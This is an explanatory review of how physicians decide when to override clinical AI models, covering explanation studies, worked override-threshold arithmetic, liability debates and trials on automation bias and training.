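Researchers have suggested that the explanations were uninformative, that the readers weren't trained to use them, or that the extra information was a burden. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and most of the experiments can test no more than one.

An explanation can reveal an error only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. Many explanations don't, since a box around a real shadow can fit a wrong diagnosis as well as the right one. Experiments can test whether more information helps by varying the explanation while keeping the advice the same. The Johns Hopkins experiment did this with boxes and examples, and found no clear difference when the advice was wrong. Chanda and colleagues added much richer explanations and found no gain in accuracy. These results suggest that better explanations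 alone won't be enough, although Spitzer and colleagues' result suggests that the format still matters.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a more demanding test. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the feature scores that explained a recommended insulin dose, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians respond to shuffled scores as they do to real ones, the content of the explanation isn't influencing them.

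Lack of training is a more plausible explanation for Jabbour's result than lack of information, because a map that highlights bone instead of lung looks different from a good one. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67 per cent of the participants didn't know that a model could be systematically biased. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts has little reason to see colour over the bones as a warning. Pesapane's breast radiologists, who spend their days reading images, seem to have made better use of their maps. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

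A proper test of the training account would vary both training and explanations. Jabbour's experiment had no trained group. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* comes closer because it combined two types of introductory tutorial with explained or unexplained advice on lung nodules. But every radiologist had a tutorial, so the study compared ways of introducing the AI and had no untrained group. Trials that teach physicians about AI before giving them wrong advice are a better test, and a later section covers them.

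Clinical skill may matter as well. In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely performed it did best with the predictions alone and lost the most when explanations were added. One possible reason is that clinicians need to know what a warning sign looks like before they can tell whether the classifier has outlined a real one. Or the extra detail may have overwhelmed the less experienced clinicians.

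Interviews give the burden account some support. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, found that the explanation closest to clinical reasoning inspired the most trust but also demanded more mental effort. However, burden alone doesn't fit Jabbour's results well. If the maps had overloaded the clinicians, they should also have reduced the benefit of the standard model, but that benefit was, if anything, larger with maps. The clinicians in Zhu and colleagues' study reported less strain but didn't become more accurate. At Johns Hopkins, physicians worked faster with the boxes, but this seems to be partly because they checked less.

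To help separate these accounts, researchers could show each clinician a map with the bones highlighted before the experiment and ask what the model had probably relied on. If clinicians who answer correctly still follow the biased model, the problem lies in how they use the information, perhaps because they are busy or reluctant to disagree. If only those who answer wrongly follow it, training has a good chance of helping.

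Few studies begin by testing whether physicians understand the explanations. The Johns Hopkins team gave physicians a tutorial and excluded 54 of its 274 initial participants for failing attention checks, but a physician can pay close attention to an explanatory box and still misunderstand it. Brown and colleagues asked people whether they understood the feature scores, but that isn't enough either.

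## When should a physician override a model?

The woman's physician had good reason to reject the risk score's estimate of 4 per cent, because the score relied on the patient's pulse, which a beta-blocker was slowing. In most disagreements with a model, a physician has no reason that clear and has to decide whether she or the model is more likely to be right.

In 1954, long before machine learning reached hospitals, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 after pooling a much larger set of studies. A common explanation is that people, unlike formulas, weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

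Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and nobody doubts how it will affect his plans. The beta-blocker comes close to meeting this standard. A feeling that the patient "looks unwell" falls well short, though it may still be informative. A physician who overrides the model for every odd detail will lose the model's advantage, so she needs some idea of how strong a reason has to be.

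### How strong must a reason be?

Suppose a physician and a model each judge whether patients have pneumonia. The model is right 90 per cent of the time and the physician, working alone, 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about a patient when the model is wrong too. For 100 patients, this gives:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
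| Model right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The physician and the model disagree about 26 patients. There are only two possible answers, so one of them must be right each time, and the model is right in 18 cases and the physician in 8. If she overrides the model every time they disagree, her accuracy is 80 per cent, the same as without the model. If she never overrides it, her accuracy is 90 per cent. To do better than that, she has to correct more errors by overriding than she introduces.

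Suppose she overrides only when she sees a warning sign, such as a film from a portable machine. Each override gains a right answer if the model was wrong and loses one if it was right, so she comes out ahead only if:

8 × (share of the model's errors with the sign) > 18 × (share of its correct answers with the sign)

Both shares refer to cases where the physician and the model disagree. To justify an override, the sign must therefore be more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as common when the model is wrong as when it is right.

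A physician can improve accuracy by overriding the model when she disagrees with it and sees a sign that is present in 60 per cent of its errors but only 10 per cent of its correct answers. Per 100 cases, she gains 4.8 right answers and loses 1.8, which raises accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent. If the sign is present in 30 per cent of the correct answers instead, she gains 4.8 but loses 5.4, and accuracy falls to just below 90 per cent. This second sign is informative, since it is twice as common when the model is wrong, but acting on it still does harm. Even with the better sign, she overrides the model in fewer than 7 of the 26 disagreements, and more than a quarter of those overrides are mistakes.

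With m for the model's accuracy and h for the physician's, the general rule is that the sign must be more common in the model's errors by a factor of:

m × (1 − h) ÷ [(1 − m) × h]

The factor rises steeply as models improve. In this table the physician is right 80 per cent of the time in every row.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 patients | Model right in | Factor the sign must exceed |
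|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| 90% | 26 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 23 | 19 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 20.6 | 19.8 | about 25 |

The value of h should be the physician's accuracy on this kind of case before she sees the model's answer. For a specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time about her own organ, the factor against the 90 per cent model is about 0.5, so she should keep her own answer unless something suggests that the model is more likely to be right.

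### When both make the same mistake

It is optimistic to assume that the physician's and the model's errors are independent, because a blurred film will often mislead both. Suppose they are both wrong about 6 patients in 100 instead of 2, with the same overall accuracies. They now disagree about 18 patients, and the model is right about 14 of them. For overriding to improve accuracy, the sign must be more than 3.5 times as common in the disagreements where the model is wrong as in those where it is right. The good sign from the first example now raises accuracy only to 91 per cent.

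Agreement between the physician and the model is also less reassuring when they share errors. If their errors are independent, they agree about 74 patients and are wrong about 2 of them, or 1 in 37. If they share errors, they agree about 82 and are wrong about 6, or roughly 1 in 14. A physician who reads the model's answer before forming her own view can come to share its errors even when the film is clear.

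### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every error has cost the same. In practice, missing a treatable pneumonia is usually worse than giving antibiotics to somebody who didn't need them. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. If B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H is the harm of treating one who doesn't, and p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranged, this gives the treatment threshold:

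treat if p > H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose the benefit of antibiotics in pneumonia is nine times the harm of giving them needlessly, so a physician should treat when the chance of pneumonia is above 10 per cent. She suspects pneumonia, the model labels the film clear, and she sees no warning sign. If half of such patients have pneumonia, and the physician and the model are each as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones, the chance of pneumonia is 8 in 26, or 31 per cent. She should give the antibiotics even though the model is probably right. If only one in ten such patients has pneumonia, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and she should withhold them.

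The decision reverses when the treatment is dangerous. If its harm is three times its benefit, treatment is justified only when the chance of disease is above 75 per cent. In the first group of patients, when the model labels the film "pneumonia" and the physician disagrees, that chance is 18 in 26, or 69 per cent, which is too low to treat.

An override can therefore be correct even when the physician believes the model's label. Software that prints only "pneumonia" or "clear" has already applied a threshold that may not suit the treatment she is considering, so a well-calibrated probability is more useful to her. Often she can also order another test before deciding whether to override. An ultrasound may be a small burden on the woman compared with the wrong treatment, and it provides new evidence rather than another interpretation of the existing evidence.

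The benefits and harms depend on the patient as well as the drug. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that people must remain accountable for treatment decisions no matter how accurate AI becomes, because somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. The argument is stronger for accountability than for weighing circumstances, since a physician can tell a language model what a patient fears and wants.

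Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how bad a model's errors are. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes NOHARM, a test built from 100 real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. The 31 language models tested made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. Scores on medical knowledge tests predicted safety only moderately well.

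### Signs a physician can observe

A physician can look for the kinds of sign that are likely to be much more common when the model is wrong than when it is right, even though nobody at a bedside knows exactly what share of the model's errors show a given sign.

A fact the model didn't have is the closest thing to a broken leg. To count, it should be reliable and push the answer in a particular direction. The beta-blocker means the woman may be sicker than her pulse suggests, so it is a reason to doubt a low risk estimate but not a high one. The physician should also check that the model lacked the fact, because a risk score without a field for medicines may still have captured some of the effect of beta-blockers through the patient's age and diagnoses.

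If a physician knows a relevant fact that a language model wasn't given, she can add it and ask again. If the answer changes sensibly, she may not need to override it. But models don't always respond well to new information. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* points to SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions about how a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the choice of treatment. A model can score nearly perfectly on multiple-choice knowledge questions and still do poorly on SCT-Bench.

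When a patient is unlike the training data, the physician should compare the model's accuracy on such patients with her own, which may also be lower. Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls to 70 per cent on bedside films while the physician's stays at 80. The factor is then about 0.6, so she should trust her own reading by default. If her accuracy falls to 65 per cent on the same films, the factor is about 1.3, and the model is still slightly more accurate. An unusual patient is a good reason to override only if the physician has seen more such patients than the training data contained, or can use information other than the film.

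The decision to override a model is easiest where it is known to fail, because others have already measured its errors there. Epic's sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour when there is no blood count, so a physician who suspects sepsis should not dismiss that suspicion because of a low score at that point. A hospital can find other failures by recording when physicians disagree with the model and what happens to the patients.

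It helps to decide which signs are reasons to doubt the model before seeing its output. In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians trusted the classifier much more when it agreed with them, and a physician who dislikes an answer can nearly always find something odd about the patient. If the portable machine is a reason to doubt the classifier, it is one whether or not the classifier agrees with her.

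### Do physicians add anything to the model?

A physician and a model together can outperform either alone if the physician has good signs of when to override the model. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises three randomised studies that measured how close physicians came to doing this. Goh and colleagues gave six diagnostic cases to 50 physicians in 2024 and five treatment cases to 92 physicians in 2025. In both studies, some of the physicians used GPT-4. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues had 20 internists work on 302 difficult published cases with a specially trained Google model, and counted how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions.

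| | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff, difficult diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how far AI moved the physicians from their own score towards the model's. Physicians who overrode the model at every disagreement would be at zero, those who never overrode it would be at 100 per cent, and those above 100 per cent would have caught some of the model's errors. None of the three groups exceeded 100 per cent. In the first study, AI barely changed the physicians' score.

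A low score for physicians working with a model doesn't prove that they rejected right answers, since some may never have got the right answer from the model. The cases were also tidy written summaries, which suit a language model better than the information available on a ward. But radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment followed most of the wrong suggestions on mammograms, so physicians seem to override too much in some settings and too little in others.

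Newer studies have mostly compared physicians with AI rather than testing the two together. Ferber and colleagues (2026) ran an autonomous system on past emergency cases from a Boston hospital. On the 311 cases that physicians also assessed, the system was right 87.8 per cent of the time and the physicians 78.1 per cent, close to the invented figures above. If their errors were independent, a sign would have to be about twice as common in the system's errors as in its correct answers to justify an override. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, it gave the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 55.3 per cent for physicians. The model worked from text alone, and the physicians could presumably also see the patients they treated, so the comparison doesn't show what an attentive physician could have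 added.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), pairing people with AI improved results where people had been better than the AI, but where the AI had been better, it produced worse results than the AI alone. Both effects could come from people keeping their own answers unless they see a strong reason to change them, which is the right rule only when they are more accurate than the AI.

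A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, also cited by Medical Economics, found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, apparently drawing on the same analysis, reports that clinicians did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. AI evidently helps the average clinician, but it is much less clear that the average clinician improves on the AI's performance.

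### Would patients do better with AI alone?

In their August 2026 *JAMA* viewpoint, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that language models already outperform physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. They also argue that once AI alone is reliably better at a task, physicians who correct it will introduce more errors than they remove, partly because of algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some cognitive medical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030.

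Besides the Khoslas' commercial interest in Curai Health, Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and other AI ventures, according to Medical Economics. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Khosla's son Neal as saying that Curai Health's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. This is a reason to look closely at which comparisons the four chose.

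Some of those comparisons put physicians at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. These published puzzle cases are deliberately hard, and few physicians would try to diagnose one without looking anything up.

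The argument that a human check must make care worse is consistent with the override rule. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. To justify an override by a physician who is right 80 per cent of the time, a sign would then have to be about 250 times as common in the model's errors as in its correct answers. Few signs other than a true broken leg would qualify. But 99.9 per cent is Emanuel's hypothetical figure, and the newest systems in the studies above fall far short of it. When the model was right 90 per cent of the time, the physician with a good sign raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The argument therefore depends on physicians continuing to override without good signs. The experiments suggest that many do so now, but they don't show that physicians can't learn to stop.

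Critics have mostly attacked the evidence. Southwick reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, insists that physicians have to stay in the loop, which assumes the point in dispute. His objections in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* are better. He says there that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis.

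In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji questions the measures used in most of the studies, which score steps in care, such as reaching a diagnosis or following a guideline. Decades of work on hospital quality have shown that improving these steps doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which decision support from a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial tested AI assisting clinicians, so it doesn't directly show how well AI works alone.

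Another critic of Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the physician Robert Wachter, accepts in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will often beat physicians when somebody has already assembled the facts, and that physicians sometimes get in the way. But he expects patients to go on valuing what physicians do beyond diagnosis and treatment selection. He compares physicians to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they had always done more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in Wachter's newsletter that keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths.

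They also point to 461 real patient visits studied by Zeltzer and colleagues. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendation, and their own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is the most relevant evidence in the exchange because the cases were unedited. But physicians may not have read the AI's recommendation, so some of the difference may not come from overrides. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study, adds that it covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints in virtual urgent care. It also reports that the AI wasn't confident enough to give a recommendation in 21 per cent of cases, which would still need someone to treat them.

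Physicians can also set a model's limits in advance instead of judging each output. Hindustan Times describes UpDoc, a system that the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin dosing advice to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians choose the targets and limits, and within them the system may advise a dose, withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial of a voice-based AI for the same task, in which patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin suits this arrangement because frequent glucose readings soon reveal a wrong dose, whereas a missed cancer can go unnoticed for months.

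### Who is liable for following or overriding?

A physician deciding whether to override a model also has to think about being sued. In the United States, a patient who claims malpractice argues that they were injured because the physician fell short of professional standards of skill and diligence. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical records, specialty guidelines and expert testimony serve as evidence. Guidelines on which drug to give for a heart attack have been developed over decades, but practice on when to reject an AI's advice is much less settled.

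Mansi and colleagues interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined tool that recommends drugs and doses. Physicians said that uncertainty about their liability would lead them to avoid using its output. Avoiding it protects a physician from one kind of lawsuit but may deprive the patient of good advice.

Following a model's advice also carries risk. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair to sue the physician in the loop when the AI was right the last 20 times and then goes wrong. A model that is right only 90 per cent of the time will give 20 right answers in a row about once in eight tries, and such a run would persuade most people to trust it. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers and two co-authors warn that assistive AI may place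 an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws that protect physicians from liability for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

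Protecting physicians only when they override a model would give them a poor incentive. In the first example, the model is right 90 per cent of the time. If the law shielded every override but a physician could be held liable whenever she followed wrong advice, her safest course would be to override at every disagreement, and her patients would get 10 fewer right answers in 100. If courts instead treated rejecting advice that turned out to be right as negligent, she would never override and would lose the 3 extra right answers she could get by acting on a good warning sign.

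A better law would take the physician's reasons into account. Funer and Wiesing (2024) give an ethical basis for this in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*. They argue that physicians have freedom of judgement only because it serves patients. A physician therefore has no right to ignore a tool that would serve her patient better, but she may, and sometimes must, refuse its recommendation when she can give reasons why it isn't best for this patient.

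The vendor's share is also hard to define. A model sold as 90 per cent accurate will be wrong about 10 patients in 100 even when it works as described, and it isn't obvious that those errors make it defective. The case against a vendor is stronger if it knew that the classifier did badly on bedside films and didn't tell the hospital. According to Kallur, the American Medical Association's framework of October 2026 assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that framework, a hospital that had the classifier's test results and kept them from its physicians would also bear some of the blame.

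State medical boards also have an interest, because they license and discipline physicians whether or not anyone sues. On 12 November, the American Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI in medical practice. The notice *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) lists the forum's subjects as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce.

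Until legislators or courts settle the matter, a physician's notes are probably her best protection. A note can be one line, such as "Low risk score discounted because beta-blocker may mask a fast pulse; admitted to intensive care." A court or medical board can then assess her reason for overriding the model, and the next physician can see what the score left out.

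## Can calibrated trust be taught?

The override rule helps only physicians who can recognise a good warning sign and resist acting on a weak one. Some medical schools have begun to teach this, but trials have barely tested whether the teaching works.

### What schools and supervisors teach now

WBUR reported in December 2025 that Stanford University requires AI training for all its medical students, but that many new doctors say they haven't been trained to use AI. The University of Cincinnati includes AI-based exercises from first-year science courses through to the clerkships, when students work on wards (Cottingham, 2026, *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*).

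Students can use AI in a course without learning when to trust it. One of Cincinnati's tools, an AI coach, guides students through a reflective writing assignment. The assignment may make them better at reflecting, but it doesn't show them what a wrong diagnosis from a language model looks like.

Neither of the bodies that accredit US medical schools and residency programmes has binding standards on AI, according to *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026), so schools can do as little about it as they like. At the AAMC's annual meeting on 7 November 2026, two educators and an AI expert urged school leaders to quickly change what they teach and how they teach it (AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*).

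McGrath and colleagues reviewed 23 articles on AI teaching in US medicine and found mostly short, isolated courses, many of them for radiologists and other specialists who work with images. Attitudes, including how far to trust a model, got the least attention. Their own framework covers skills, attitudes and knowledge throughout a physician's career. A first-year student would learn about automation bias in a statistics course, and a resident would practise checking a model's output on the ward. Learners would practise verification on "AI-fail" cases, in which the model was wrong. McGrath and colleagues are trying the framework in a four-week elective at the University of California, Davis, but have not yet published results. They plan to measure students' readiness for AI with a questionnaire before and after the course, but the questionnaire won't show whether the students make safer decisions.

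Supervisors on the ward can start sooner. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, propose a method called DEFT-AI for discussing a case in which a trainee has used AI. (Abdulnour is the physician who kept his patient on broad-spectrum antibiotics.) The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching, as UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* spells out. With a trainee who had used the language model for the woman in the emergency department, it might go like this:

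1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks how the trainee put the case together, what he typed into the model, and whether its answer replaced his own or added to it.
2. Evidence: she asks what supports heart failure and what counts against it, such as the fever. She also asks what evidence there is that the model is reliable for this kind of question.
3. Feedback: the trainee says what he missed, and she responds. He may realise that he pasted in the ambulance crew's guess.
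4. Teaching: she fills the gaps in his medicine and in his use of AI, and advises him how to use the model next time.

For risky or uncertain tasks, the advice is to divide the work and leave the critical decisions to the physician. For routine, low-risk tasks, a trainee can work back and forth with the model more freely. The method needs no new course, but it depends on supervisors who know enough about language models to ask good questions, and many learned medicine before these tools existed. The method is still a proposal, and its effect on trainees' decisions needs testing.

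Burk-Rafel and Wachter call this skill supervisory reasoning in their October 2026 *JAMA* article. According to Politis, they mean the ability to evaluate a model's suggestion independently, spot its errors, and decide whether to accept it, change it or gather more information. It requires calibrated trust and metacognition, the ability to notice and adjust one's own thinking. They want trainees to practise with and without AI, and to work through simulated cases with planted errors.

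To make room, Burk-Rafel and Wachter would cut some memorisation but keep the foundations of physiology and pharmacology, along with whatever a physician needs in an emergency. It is hard to decide which facts physicians should still memorise. The woman's physician doubted the risk score because she remembered that beta-blockers slow the pulse. If she hadn't remembered, she would have needed some other reason to look it up.

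### Twenty hours of training and three planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues tested how physicians trained to use AI respond when its advice is wrong. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

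Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. For 22 physicians chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. The other 22 saw the unaltered recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

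| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14.0-point loss is an average over all six vignettes. If the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been closer to 40 points. These rough figures suggest that the 14.0-point average understates how much a wrong answer lowers the score of a physician who reads it.

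The trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or 30.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, gives its aim as measuring that bias, and the researchers use the gap between the groups as the measure. But a colleague's mistaken opinion or an error in a textbook might have lowered these physicians' diagnostic scores just as much. To test this, researchers could give a third group the same errors but attribute them to a human specialist. If that group's scores fell as much, the problem would be how physicians handle advice in general.

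The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a language model's fluent, assured prose makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. Whether a physician overtrusts language models in particular or any confident adviser makes little difference to a patient who receives the wrong treatment. It does affect what to teach, because a course on how language models work would do little for a physician who trusts any confident adviser.

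### What would show that training works?

The most convincing trial would randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. The mixture is necessary because a course can reduce errors from wrong advice just by making physicians suspicious of all advice. The table uses invented scores for three groups.

| | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice | Average if 1 in 10 answers is wrong | Average if half are wrong |
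|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85 | 60 | 82.5 | 72.5 |
| Learned to spot warning signs | 85 | 72 | 83.7 | 78.5 |
| Learned general suspicion | 77 | 72 | 76.5 | 74.5 |

Training that makes physicians suspicious of AI advice in general looks like an improvement in a test where half of the advice is wrong, as it was for Qazi's second group. The same training would make patients worse off if the tool were right nine times out of ten.

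An earlier trial by Qazi's group, with 58 physicians in Pakistan, could be read as showing a large benefit from training. Physicians who used GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those limited to conventional resources scored 43 per cent (LUMS). In the US trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only about 2 points. The physicians in Pakistan had training and the Americans didn't, which might explain the difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests this.

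But *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the preprint of the Pakistani trial, reports that all participants were trained, including those who then worked without the model. The 28-point gap between the two groups therefore measures what the tool added. The two trials also differed in country, model and cases, and physicians who score 43 per cent without AI have far more room to improve than those who score 74.

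Smaller teaching experiments have a similar gap. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. Even if students taught this way do well, it is hard to tell whether the lecture or the practice helped them.

There is a theoretical reason to expect teaching to help. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people can't match their trust to a system's abilities without a reasonably accurate idea of what it does well and where it fails. Otherwise, they rely on first impressions and prior attitudes. The argument concerns schoolchildren and isn't based on data from physicians. The paper also doesn't specify how detailed that idea has to be.

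### Can physicians learn from a model's mistakes?

Physicians might not need a course if they could learn a model's weaknesses by seeing how its advice turns out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians an unusually clear chance to do so. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.

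The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
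|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. On average they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others, so about 19 patients in the first group recovered and 14 in the second. Only a physician who compared just the treated patients in each group would have seen the same recovery rate, 70 per cent, in both. Even then, with only 27 and 17 patients to compare, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 28 percentage points, so it wasn't unreasonable to keep some trust in the labels.

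That excuse doesn't apply to the useless drug, which physicians rated at 67.6 for the first group even though the patients they left untreated recovered just as often as those they treated. In both experiments, the rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who got better. Many physicians may have reported that percentage without considering how many patients would have recovered without the drug.

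People made this mistake long before AI. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern in internet volunteers, in a study that didn't attribute the labels to an AI. The physicians also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, and they may have assumed it had been. As the researchers acknowledge, it is usually sensible to follow a validated classification of an unfamiliar disease.

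The experiments measured treatment choices and beliefs about the drug but didn't track trust from one patient to the next. The researchers asked only the first group how reliable the AI seemed, and they asked only once. The physicians' answers averaged 3.65 out of 5 and didn't predict how they treated their patients.

Clinicians who see a model fail can also overreact. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there reported losing confidence in the tool after it gave advice that didn't fit, and they ignored many of its good recommendations. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which trust collapsed after people saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected range.

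Useful feedback would show physicians how often a model errs on each type of case. Suppose a classifier reads 100 films, 10 of them taken at the bedside, and gets 3 of the bedside films and 7 of the other 90 wrong. A physician who remembers only the errors will recall more from ordinary films, although the error rate on bedside films is almost four times as high (30 per cent against 8). If a teacher instead shows her the classifier's readings of 50 films of each kind and reveals the right answer after each, she will see about 15 errors on bedside films and 4 on the others. Ward work rarely provides such a balanced sample, and the right answer often arrives weeks later or never, but a hospital could assemble a balanced set from old films in an afternoon.

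### Changing what the physician sees

Designers can also build the warning into the tool. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Again, all the physicians had completed training, which lasted at least ten hours according to the registry entry on DecenTrialz.

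The design combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, meant to make physicians expect some errors, with an accuracy rating for each case. Three language models from different families rated the recommendation, and the physician saw their average as a number and a green, amber or red light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

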